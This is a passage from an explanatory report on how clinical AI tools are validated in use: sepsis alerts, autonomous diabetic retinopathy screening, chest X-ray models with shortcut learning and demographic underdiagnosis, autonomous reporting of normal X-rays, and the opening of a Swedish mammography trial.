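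However, the two figures come from different tasks. The Summa test used emergency patients, among whom sepsis is easier to pick out, while the Michigan test used admitted patients. False alarms were probably frequent at Summa as well. Averaged over all levels of sensitivity, the positive predictive value there was between 18% and 25%, about the same as the 24% for Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham. The Summa test was also not fully independent. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 authors, of whom 11 worked at Duke and one at Summa.

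## Diabetic eye screening: diagnosis without a doctor, within stated limits

IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye, makes a diagnosis itself, whereas the sepsis models only send alerts and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it, making it the first authorised autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics (then called IDx), now sells it as LumineticsCore. The FDA gave it more authority than Epic's model has, but only for one disease, one group of patients and one camera, and only after a trial in the kind of clinic that would use it.

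### What the system decides

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best at an early stage, when many patients have no symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule. IDx-DR, the AI system tested in the trial, moves the examination into primary care clinics, which these patients already visit.

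A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the four photographs are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. If they are inadequate, the system gives no diagnosis. Otherwise, a second algorithm checks for separate signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one of two results. If it detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should come back for another test in 12 months. "More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard research scale, or macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), in at least one eye.

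A specialist who examines a patient after a false positive finds the mistake before any treatment, but after a false negative the patient goes home and nobody looks at the photographs. The FDA accepted the risk of false negatives, according to its decision summary (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), because the disease progresses slowly, later tests give more chances to find it, and patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The last reason is weak, since the system is meant for people who often skip that visit.

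### The trial behind the authorisation

The trial ran from January to July 2017 at ten primary care sites across the United States. IDx paid for it, and the lead researcher was a director and shareholder of the company. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the software and results until the data were final. The researchers fixed their endpoints in advance, with advice from the FDA.

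The study of IDx-DR enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, of whom 819 had both an IDx-DR result and a reference diagnosis. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Partway through, the researchers sought out patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. After a statistical correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

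Both figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%. Sensitivity did so only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The trial's formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. Doctors' examinations, the alternative to the system, also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same research scale. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is rough.

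The reference diagnoses came from an independent reading centre in Wisconsin. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each patient's eyes with a different camera, and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the system's answer. This avoids the main problem with the sepsis studies, where the definition of a case could depend on what doctors had suspected or done.

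The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity or site. But the trial included only 198 people with the disease, so it could have missed a considerable difference. Black participants made up 28% of those analysed. If the disease was equally common among them, about 55 had it, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 87% only to within about nine percentage points. Only 12 of the participants analysed were Asian, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity in that group.

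### Testing the clinic as well as the algorithm

An almost identical version of the system had scored a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. That test used photographs that had already been taken, whereas in the 2017 trial, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training and with no further help. The trial result therefore also reflects the staff's mistakes, the instructions on the screen and the patients' willingness to sit still and try again.

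Only 64.7% of patients had four usable photographs at the first attempt, and another 11.7% did after one or two retries. For the remaining 23.6%, the clinic had to widen the pupils with eye drops. With all these steps, 96.1% of the patients who had a reference diagnosis received a result from the system. A clinic that used the same algorithm without the drops would send about a quarter of its patients home without a result. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that in practice only eye specialists can give the drops, which would defeat the purpose of screening in primary care. Most of them work for a competitor, AEYE Health, and the clinics in the IDx-DR trial did manage to give the drops.

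The new setting does not explain the whole drop from 97% to 87%. In the laboratory, experts had made the reference diagnosis from the same photographs that the algorithm used, so neither could detect disease outside the frame. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that tested a newer system against two reference diagnoses. The system's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when compared with experts who read the same photographs, but 79.6% when compared with wider photographs and a thickness scan of the same eyes. A buyer who compares two products by their published sensitivity therefore needs to know which reference diagnosis each study used.

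### When the photographs are inadequate

Abstention protects patients only if someone follows up. Under the FDA's instructions, the clinic must retest or refer anyone without a result, partly because a cataract or severe eye disease can cloud the photograph and prevent a result. According to the trial paper, 10 of the 33 people for whom the system gave no result had more than mild retinopathy. Figures in a 2022 application, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, imply 5 of 31.

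The 2022 figures cover 203 people with the disease and 647 without it. The system gave no result for 31 of these people. If the clinic refers all 31 and they all attend, specialists will see 178 of the 203 people with the disease, or 87.7%. If none of the 31 attend, specialists will see 173, or 85.2%. If all 31 attend, 14% of people without the disease will make an unnecessary visit, compared with about 10% of those who got a result.

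These failures were unevenly distributed. According to the demographic figures in the 2018 paper, 13% of Black participants and 6% of white participants were excluded from the accuracy analysis because either the system or the reading centre had no usable result for them. Almost half of those excluded had a lens that was clouded or could not be graded, compared with a tenth of those included. The paper reports that the difference in lens condition was statistically significant but the difference in race was not. Sensitivity and specificity cannot show such differences because they are calculated without the excluded participants.

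Developers partly decide how often a system abstains. The 2022 application was for a new image check, which the company tested on the trial's existing photographs. The new check accepted slightly more patients' first photographs than the old one (64.9% against 62.7%) but slightly fewer final ones (95.2% against 96.4%). A developer can give more patients an answer by accepting worse photographs, but the algorithm then has to diagnose cases it would otherwise have passed to a person.

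### How the trial's conditions became limits

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for an intended use that closely follows the trial. Each limit marks a condition under which nobody had yet shown that the system works:

| Limit | Reason for caution | Evidence that could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (the trial took people aged 22 and over) | Younger retinas reflect more light, which software can mistake for disease | An accuracy trial in children and teenagers |
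| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | The trial excluded these patients, and some have scars from laser treatment | A trial in patients with known disease, with an output suited to their care |
| Topcon NW400 camera | All the photographs that the system analysed came from this model | New photographs from the other camera, taken by ordinary staff and checked against an equally strong reference |

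Some evidence supports the reason given for the age limit. IDx-DR had a higher specificity in people over 65, which the researchers attribute to the shinier retinas of younger patients. A randomised trial called ACCESS has since tested autonomous screening in young people with diabetes, and *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which reviews such systems, reports that every participant offered autonomous screening completed it. This is good evidence that the system makes screening easier for young people, but not that its results are correct.

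A new accuracy figure would not be enough to justify relaxing the second limit. Patients who already have retinopathy need to know whether it is getting worse and whether to treat it, and they can't learn either from a result of "more than mild".

The authorisation also covers only one disease, diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result. The result was correct for retinopathy, but a patient who took it to mean their eyes were healthy might skip an examination for glaucoma. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the system does not screen for other diseases.

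### Moving to a handheld camera

A handheld camera is cheaper and smaller than a tabletop one and can go to the patient, but it tends to produce poorer pictures. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of usable photographs when staff use handheld cameras without widening the pupils.

AEYE Health's AEYE-DS was already cleared for the same Topcon camera as IDx-DR when the company asked to add a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. The algorithm stayed the same, but the company still had to run new studies on patients. The clearance summary from FDA (2024) describes two, with 317 and 362 people. As in the IDx-DR trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before, and an independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from wider photographs and thickness scans. To test consistency, three operators also photographed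 21 people repeatedly with two cameras of the same model. The results agreed 95% of the time between operators and 97% between cameras.

Digital Diagnostics tried a similar move with a different handheld camera, the RetinaVue 700. It adapted its algorithm to the camera's lower contrast and smaller field of view, and Abràmoff and colleagues tested the result in their 2024 trial. The table sets the main results side by side:

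| System and camera | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Received an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, Topcon tabletop | 900 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon tabletop | 517 | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora handheld, first study | 317 | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora handheld, second study | 362 | 93% | 89% | 99% |
| Successor to IDx-DR, RetinaVue handheld | 626 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 95.8% |

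AEYE-DS seems to have lost little or no accuracy with the new camera, but only about 12% of the people in each handheld study had the disease, or roughly 40 cases. The confidence interval for sensitivity is therefore wide, from 79% to 97% in the first study. The successor to IDx-DR did worse than the original. It missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mainly because the damage lay outside the area that the camera captures. Experts who read the same photographs missed those 14 and nine others. A better algorithm could not have found damage that the photographs did not show, so it matters that the authorisation names a camera.

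Abràmoff and colleagues defend the less sensitive combination by arguing that more clinics can afford it. They calculate that it would find more cases in total if it reached at least 7% more patients than the tabletop version. This argument is reasonable for clinics that would otherwise offer no screening, but it doesn't apply to a clinic that already has the tabletop camera, which would miss more disease if it switched.

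### Seven algorithms on the same images

The table cannot be used to rank the products, because each trial had different patients and IDx recruited extra people at high risk. A fair ranking requires running every algorithm on the same images. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues did this in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated AI Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021). They ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images, regardless of image quality, from 23,724 US veterans who had attended screening in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018.

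The seven algorithms ranged in sensitivity from 51% to 86%, and the least sensitive missed about half of the patients who needed a referral. Companies had offered all seven as screening tools, and one had FDA authorisation. All seven were tested on the same images, so differences in patients or cameras cannot explain the spread.

The study tested algorithms, not workflows. Some of the photographs were years old, and nobody could retake a blurred one or widen a patient's pupils, as staff in the IDx-DR trial did for many patients. Some of the algorithms would probably do better in a clinic that followed their instructions. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, reached a sensitivity of 95.7% over 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Consistent photography may help explain this result, since national programmes in rich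 countries typically employ trained photographers, use fixed cameras and widen every patient's pupils. A health service that works differently cannot assume it will get the same result, and the cheapest way to find out is to run the algorithm on the service's own stored photographs before buying it.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists and 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in its screening programme photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take weeks to reply. Google developed a deep-learning system to give results on the spot, and it had performed well on stored Thai images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses at eleven clinics used the system, based on observations and interviews.

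Pupils shrink in bright light, and few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, so many photographs came out too dim or blurred to meet the system's strict quality threshold. During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the images. A nurse or specialist could sometimes see in a rejected photograph that the eye was healthy, but the rules still required a referral. The patient then had to travel to a hospital on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay. Beede and colleagues also found that slow internet connections delayed results while patients queued.

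A high threshold makes sense for the developer, because the system then diagnoses only from photographs it can read well. In these clinics, however, it shifted the burden of poor lighting onto patients and hospitals. Accuracy figures would not have shown this, because a rejected image counts as neither right nor wrong.

A later accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had favourable results. It covered 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who checked the same images.

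In that study the system had less authority than IDx-DR. It gave its recommendation at once, but a specialist reviewed every image as a safety measure. The system alone missed fewer cases than the reviewers alone, but the study's figures do not show how many cases the two would miss together. A health ministry would need to know that before removing the reviewer. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight or unreadable images. Screening on this scale can mean that the shortage is of specialists to see patients rather than to read photographs.

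### Results from routine use

Authorisation has not led to wide use in the United States. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in describing their rivals as impractical, say the first two autonomous systems do less than 0.1% of eye screenings, although insurers pay for them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, and adds that the company accepts legal liability for the system's diagnoses. The two figures can both be true if each clinic screens few patients.

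Studies still report unusable images less well than any other result. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies from low- and middle-income countries left these images out of their accuracy figures. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, also reports accuracy only for patients with readable images.

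*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study, tested AI screening on 343 people at a community health centre in Moga, in the Indian state of Punjab. The AI accepted 99.5% of their eyes as readable, compared with 96.1% in the IDx-DR trial. Human graders rejected 50 of the 686 eyes as unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the AI issued results for nearly all of those 50. It also missed disease in eyes that the graders could read, finding 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and only 26.5% of those with macular oedema. A very low abstention rate can therefore mean either that the photographs are good or that the system's quality check is too lax, and only a comparison with human graders can show which.

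A correct referral prevents blindness only if the patient attends the appointment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a randomised trial in Rwanda in which an AI system screened 827 people and 275 met its criteria for referral to a specialist. Half of those 275 learned the result immediately, and the others heard after a human had graded the images. In the first group 51.5% attended their appointment, against 39.6% in the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Since both groups had met the same referral criteria, the benefit came from the speed of the answer.

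Almost half of the referred patients did not attend, even when they received an immediate result. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, concludes that the technology alone does not produce the gains in attendance. It recommends that clinics also counsel patients on the spot, help them book the appointment and give them a personal report. Trials of diagnostic accuracy do not test these steps, but a correctly diagnosed patient can still go blind without them.

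## Chest X-ray models: unequal errors and reports without a radiologist

The eye-screening programs look for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, including pneumonia, cancer and broken ribs. Software that reports an X-ray as normal has to rule out all of them. Since 2022 a European certificate has allowed one product to do this with no radiologist looking at the image. Research on chest X-ray models gives reason for caution, because a model may rely on features of the hospital instead of the disease, and may miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others.

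### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model learns to use a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. The best-known example in chest imaging is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

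A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading because the network gained from recognizing where each image came from. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Most pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most non-cases from the NIH, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

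A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions were enough on their own. It also separated images from Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department without error. Those departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so even a model built for one hospital can use differences between departments' images as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

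To check that the difference in disease rates was to blame, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

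The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on internal tests and the worse it scored on external ones. A buyer choosing among the three models by internal score would have picked the one that performed worst in Indiana.

The study's AUCs for Indiana are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and models trained on a single hospital's data showed no significant loss of performance there. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia whenever a report mentioned it as a possibility, which partly explains its high pneumonia rate.

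These networks are now old and worked on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Training on data from many centres has since reduced the problem but not removed it. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% specificity at outside sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. Lower specificity takes up radiologists' time, which is less dangerous than missing disease, but a sensitivity of 85% is far too low for software used to send patients home. Performance can also fall at a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a Covid-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran to January 2022.

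### Disease missed more often in some groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of several, then counted how often each model labelled a sick person healthy. This happened more often to women, Black patients, the youngest patients and those insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The error was even more common among patients in two such groups, for example Hispanic women.

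Newer and larger models have the same fault. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be applied to many tasks. The share of sick patients it labelled healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group included more than 25,000 women, so chance cannot explain a gap that large.

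Researchers disagree about whether such gaps come from the model, the labels or differing disease rates, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model saw too few examples from a group, more data would help. But software extracts many labels from radiologists' old reports. If radiologists missed disease more often in some groups, both the training and test data contain their mistakes, and more data of the same sort would repeat them. The measured gap could then be larger or smaller than the real one, and independent experts would have to reread the X-rays to find out which.

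Different disease rates can produce a gap even if the model ranks patients equally well within every group. Young people are less often ill, so a model tends to give them lower scores. If one threshold applies to everyone, more of the sick young people fall below it. In the 2025 study, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which supports this explanation. A model that was worse at reading one group's X-rays would tend to make more errors of both kinds. Wrong labels could also produce this pattern, because a model trained on data where sick people in one group are labelled healthy would learn to give that group low scores. A hospital can reduce the misses by setting a lower threshold for the group, but this causes more false alarms in it.

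### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Developers can also train a model to make its errors more equal between demographic groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such corrections still work on patients from other sources, using six chest X-ray datasets from around the world along with images of skin and eyes. Earlier research had shown that a model can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray. Yang and colleagues found that models use this information as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Methods that suppress the shortcut closed most of the gap on new patients from the original source, but often not on patients from elsewhere. The models that were fairest on the original source were not reliably the fairest on other sources, where models that encoded the least demographic information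 tended to do better.

The likely reason is the same one that made the pneumonia model fail. A correction balances errors between groups based on the link between group and disease at one hospital, and that link differs at the next. Hospitals therefore need to validate a developer's claim that its product is equally accurate for men and women on their own patients, separately for each group, but few have enough cases to do so.

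### How many cases a subgroup needs

The 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana show the difficulty. At the threshold that Zech and colleagues used, their model caught 38 of them, a sensitivity of 97.4%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity p at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time:

39 × p³⁸ × (1 − p) + p³⁹ = 0.025

Solving for p gives a lower end of 0.865, and a similar calculation gives an upper end of 0.999. The model might therefore miss anywhere from one case in a thousand to more than one in eight. This range is slightly too favorable to the model, because the researchers chose the threshold to catch at least 95% of cases on the same X-rays.

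For larger samples, a simpler formula gives the number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin w on either side:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / w²

If the sensitivity is about 95%, a subgroup needs the following numbers. The last two columns show how many of its members' X-rays someone would have to collect to find that many cases, at roughly the pneumonia rates of Indiana and Mount Sinai:

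| Margin | True cases | X-rays if 1% are cases | X-rays if 34% are cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 73 | 7,300 | 215 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 45,600 | 1,340 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 182,500 | 5,370 |

If the subgroup makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients, the hospital would need ten times as many X-rays in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 95% in one group and 90% in another, a study needs about 430 true cases in each group.

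The test mainly takes expert time. If two radiologists each spent a minute on every one of 45,600 X-rays, testing for one disease in one group would take 1,520 hours. A developer can save most of that time by searching old reports for known cases. But those reports contain only the disease that a radiologist noticed, so the test would leave out the cases radiologists missed, which matter most when the AI is the only reader.

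Published evaluations are often much smaller. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested how well the product qXR recognises normal X-rays at a British hospital trust. Five of the seven authors worked for its maker. Of 522 X-rays, 458 were normal and 64 were abnormal. By the rule of three, even if qXR had caught all 64, its true miss rate for abnormal X-rays could still be almost 5%, and the uncertainty would be greater within any one age group or sex.

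### How software selects the X-rays it reports alone

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the European certificate in 2022. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off adult X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, and sends all the others to a radiologist. The only errors that no radiologist reviews are therefore false all-clears, the same type of error that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found to be unequally distributed.

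The amount of work it takes over depends on a threshold. The software estimates how likely each X-ray is to show something abnormal, and reports only those with a very low estimate. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) shows what happens as the threshold moves. The researchers ran a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists had judged 1,231 of these to be remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

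| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared correctly | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 9% | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 18% | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 20% | about 25 |

Going from the first row to the second spares radiologists from reading 165 more X-rays but adds about 11 mistakes. The next step spares them only 41 more and adds about 12 mistakes. The easy cases run out quickly, so a hospital that wants to save more time soon has to accept many more errors.

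### Comparison with radiologists

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Danish study, tested a commercial tool at a cautious threshold on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses. The tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%). These were 7.8% of all the X-rays, so the saving in work would be modest.

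It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. Nine showed only minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was critical. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the patient, a 44-year-old man with chest pain whose faint pneumonia showed up on a CT scan five hours later. The radiologist who wrote the original report had also missed it.

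The tool detected 616 of 617 critical X-rays (99.8%), whereas the hospitals' written reports had identified 558 of 597 (93.5%). The comparison favors the software because it achieved its sensitivity by leaving 309 of the 429 normal X-rays uncleared. A radiologist who called that many healthy people possibly ill would also miss very little.

For a fairer comparison, the 2024 study set its tool to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%. The tool then missed critical findings in 27 patients, while the reports missed them in 14. In HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, Plesner explains that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. The tool had no more critical misses than the reports once its sensitivity was at least 95.4%. Software that replaces a radiologist therefore has to catch more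 disease overall than the radiologist, because its misses tend to be more serious.

For a patient with an automatic report, the share of cleared patients who have a critical finding matters more than sensitivity. In the 2023 study, the tool cleared 130 people, and one of them had a critical finding. With so few cleared patients, the 95% confidence interval for that rate reaches about 4%. One miss is also too few to show whether the risk is higher for women or younger patients.

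### When the patient mix changes

The reliability of an automatic "normal" report, like that of an alert, depends on the base rate. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 47%, as at the middle threshold above. Among 10,000 people at a check-up clinic where 2% have an abnormal X-ray, it clears about 4,600, including two whose X-rays are abnormal. Among 10,000 hospital patients of whom 60% have an abnormal X-ray, it clears about 1,900, including 60 whose X-rays are abnormal. The chance that a "normal" report is wrong is therefore about one in 2,300 at the clinic and one in 32 at the hospital.

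Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such tools. Their counts allow a comparison across very different populations:

| Patients | Abnormal X-rays | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of "normal" results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 0.3% | 33% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
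| South Korea, health checks | 11% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands, hospitals | 13% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Denmark, hospitals (2023) | 72% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The table can't be used to rank the tools, because the studies used different products and different definitions of "abnormal", and most of the Danish errors were trivial. But it does show that the last column is a poor guide to the quality of the software. The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of its "normal" results were correct because hardly anyone was ill. If a hospital adopted it because of that 99.9%, it would send many sick people home.

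The reviewers conclude that these tools are ready for clinical practice, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Much of their confidence comes from a Moscow study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, which Vasilev also led. The software cleared 54.8% of the X-rays and made clinically significant errors in 0.05% of all of them. The reviewers report a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. However, they count no false alarms and treat 45% of the people screened as abnormal, while their own introduction gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. They seem to have counted every X-ray that the software did not clear as truly abnormal. The low number of missed cases, 290, is a real and encouraging result, but the sensitivity would be 99.0% if 5% of the people had an abnormal X-ray, and 95.0% if 1% did.

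The safest use is therefore among people who are mostly healthy, where the software also saves the most work. In the 2023 Danish study, it cleared 11.6% of outpatient X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink in check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Good results there would not justify using it in an emergency department in the same city.

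### Approvals and checks after the radiologist leaves

Before receiving its certificate, ChestLink spent more than a year in supervised use and processed 500,000 X-rays, according to MedImaging International's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement* (2022). For each new customer, Oxipit first validates the software locally by running it on up to a couple of years of the customer's own X-rays and comparing the results with the old reports. Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, recommends full autonomy for sites that have already used a semi-autonomous version. These steps test the software on the customer's own patients and scanners, but old reports are an imperfect standard. Those in the 2023 Danish study had missed 6.5% of critical findings.

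Other companies have followed. AuntMinnie's *Lunit updates chest x-ray software, secures CE mark* reports that software from Lunit, a Korean competitor, automatically produces reports for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. The software was certified in Europe in 2025. In September 2026, the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that closes breast screening cases on its own, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

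Recent American decisions concern tools with less authority. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software, built on a foundation model, that marks suspected abnormalities. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary report text. That designation speeds up a product's review but does not permit its sale.

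British law forbids autonomous reporting because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They want a way to change this because the country has a 30% shortage of radiologists, but they list problems that an accuracy study does not settle. Experts have not agreed on what "normal" means for an elderly patient with old lung damage. A report is also supposed to interpret the image for a particular patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and an automatic "normal" report could discourage a doctor from ordering one.

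Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, to replace the disagreements that normally reveal errors. The Kaunas clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. If ChestLink cleared 40% of them, the top of the range that Oxipit gives, a 5% sample would be 2,200 X-rays. At one error per 1,000 reports, the sample would contain about two errors, and if the error rate doubled, it would contain about four. Chance could easily produce that difference, so an audit of this size would reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a gradual decline.

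Vasilev and colleagues propose instead that two different programs read every X-ray and that a radiologist reviews it if either program flags it. They estimate that this would reduce the savings only from 43.7% to 40.4% of costs, and they expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. A second program would catch some of the first one's mistakes, but probably not all of them, because both programs would probably miss a pneumonia so faint that the radiologist missed it too.

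## Breast screening: a randomised trial and the effect of a scanner update

Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because two readers are more accurate than one. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time reading normal mammograms twice, and many countries have too few radiologists. AI can take over part of the work by choosing which women need a second reader, acting as the second reader, or clearing the least suspicious mammograms without any radiologist reading them, as ChestLink does with chest X-rays.

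A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide which women's mammograms needed a second reader. It randomised more than 100,000 women and followed them long enough to count the cancers that appeared after a normal result. In Scotland, researchers found that a routine software update on mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom a different AI product would have recalled for more tests.

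### What the AI decided in MASAI

In standard double reading, two radiologists each judge the mammogram. In Norway, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a case usually goes to a consensus discussion if either of them flags it. MASAI compared this kind of reading with a system in which software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report how the scores divided the work:

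| AI score | Share of examinations | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 92.1% | One radiologist |
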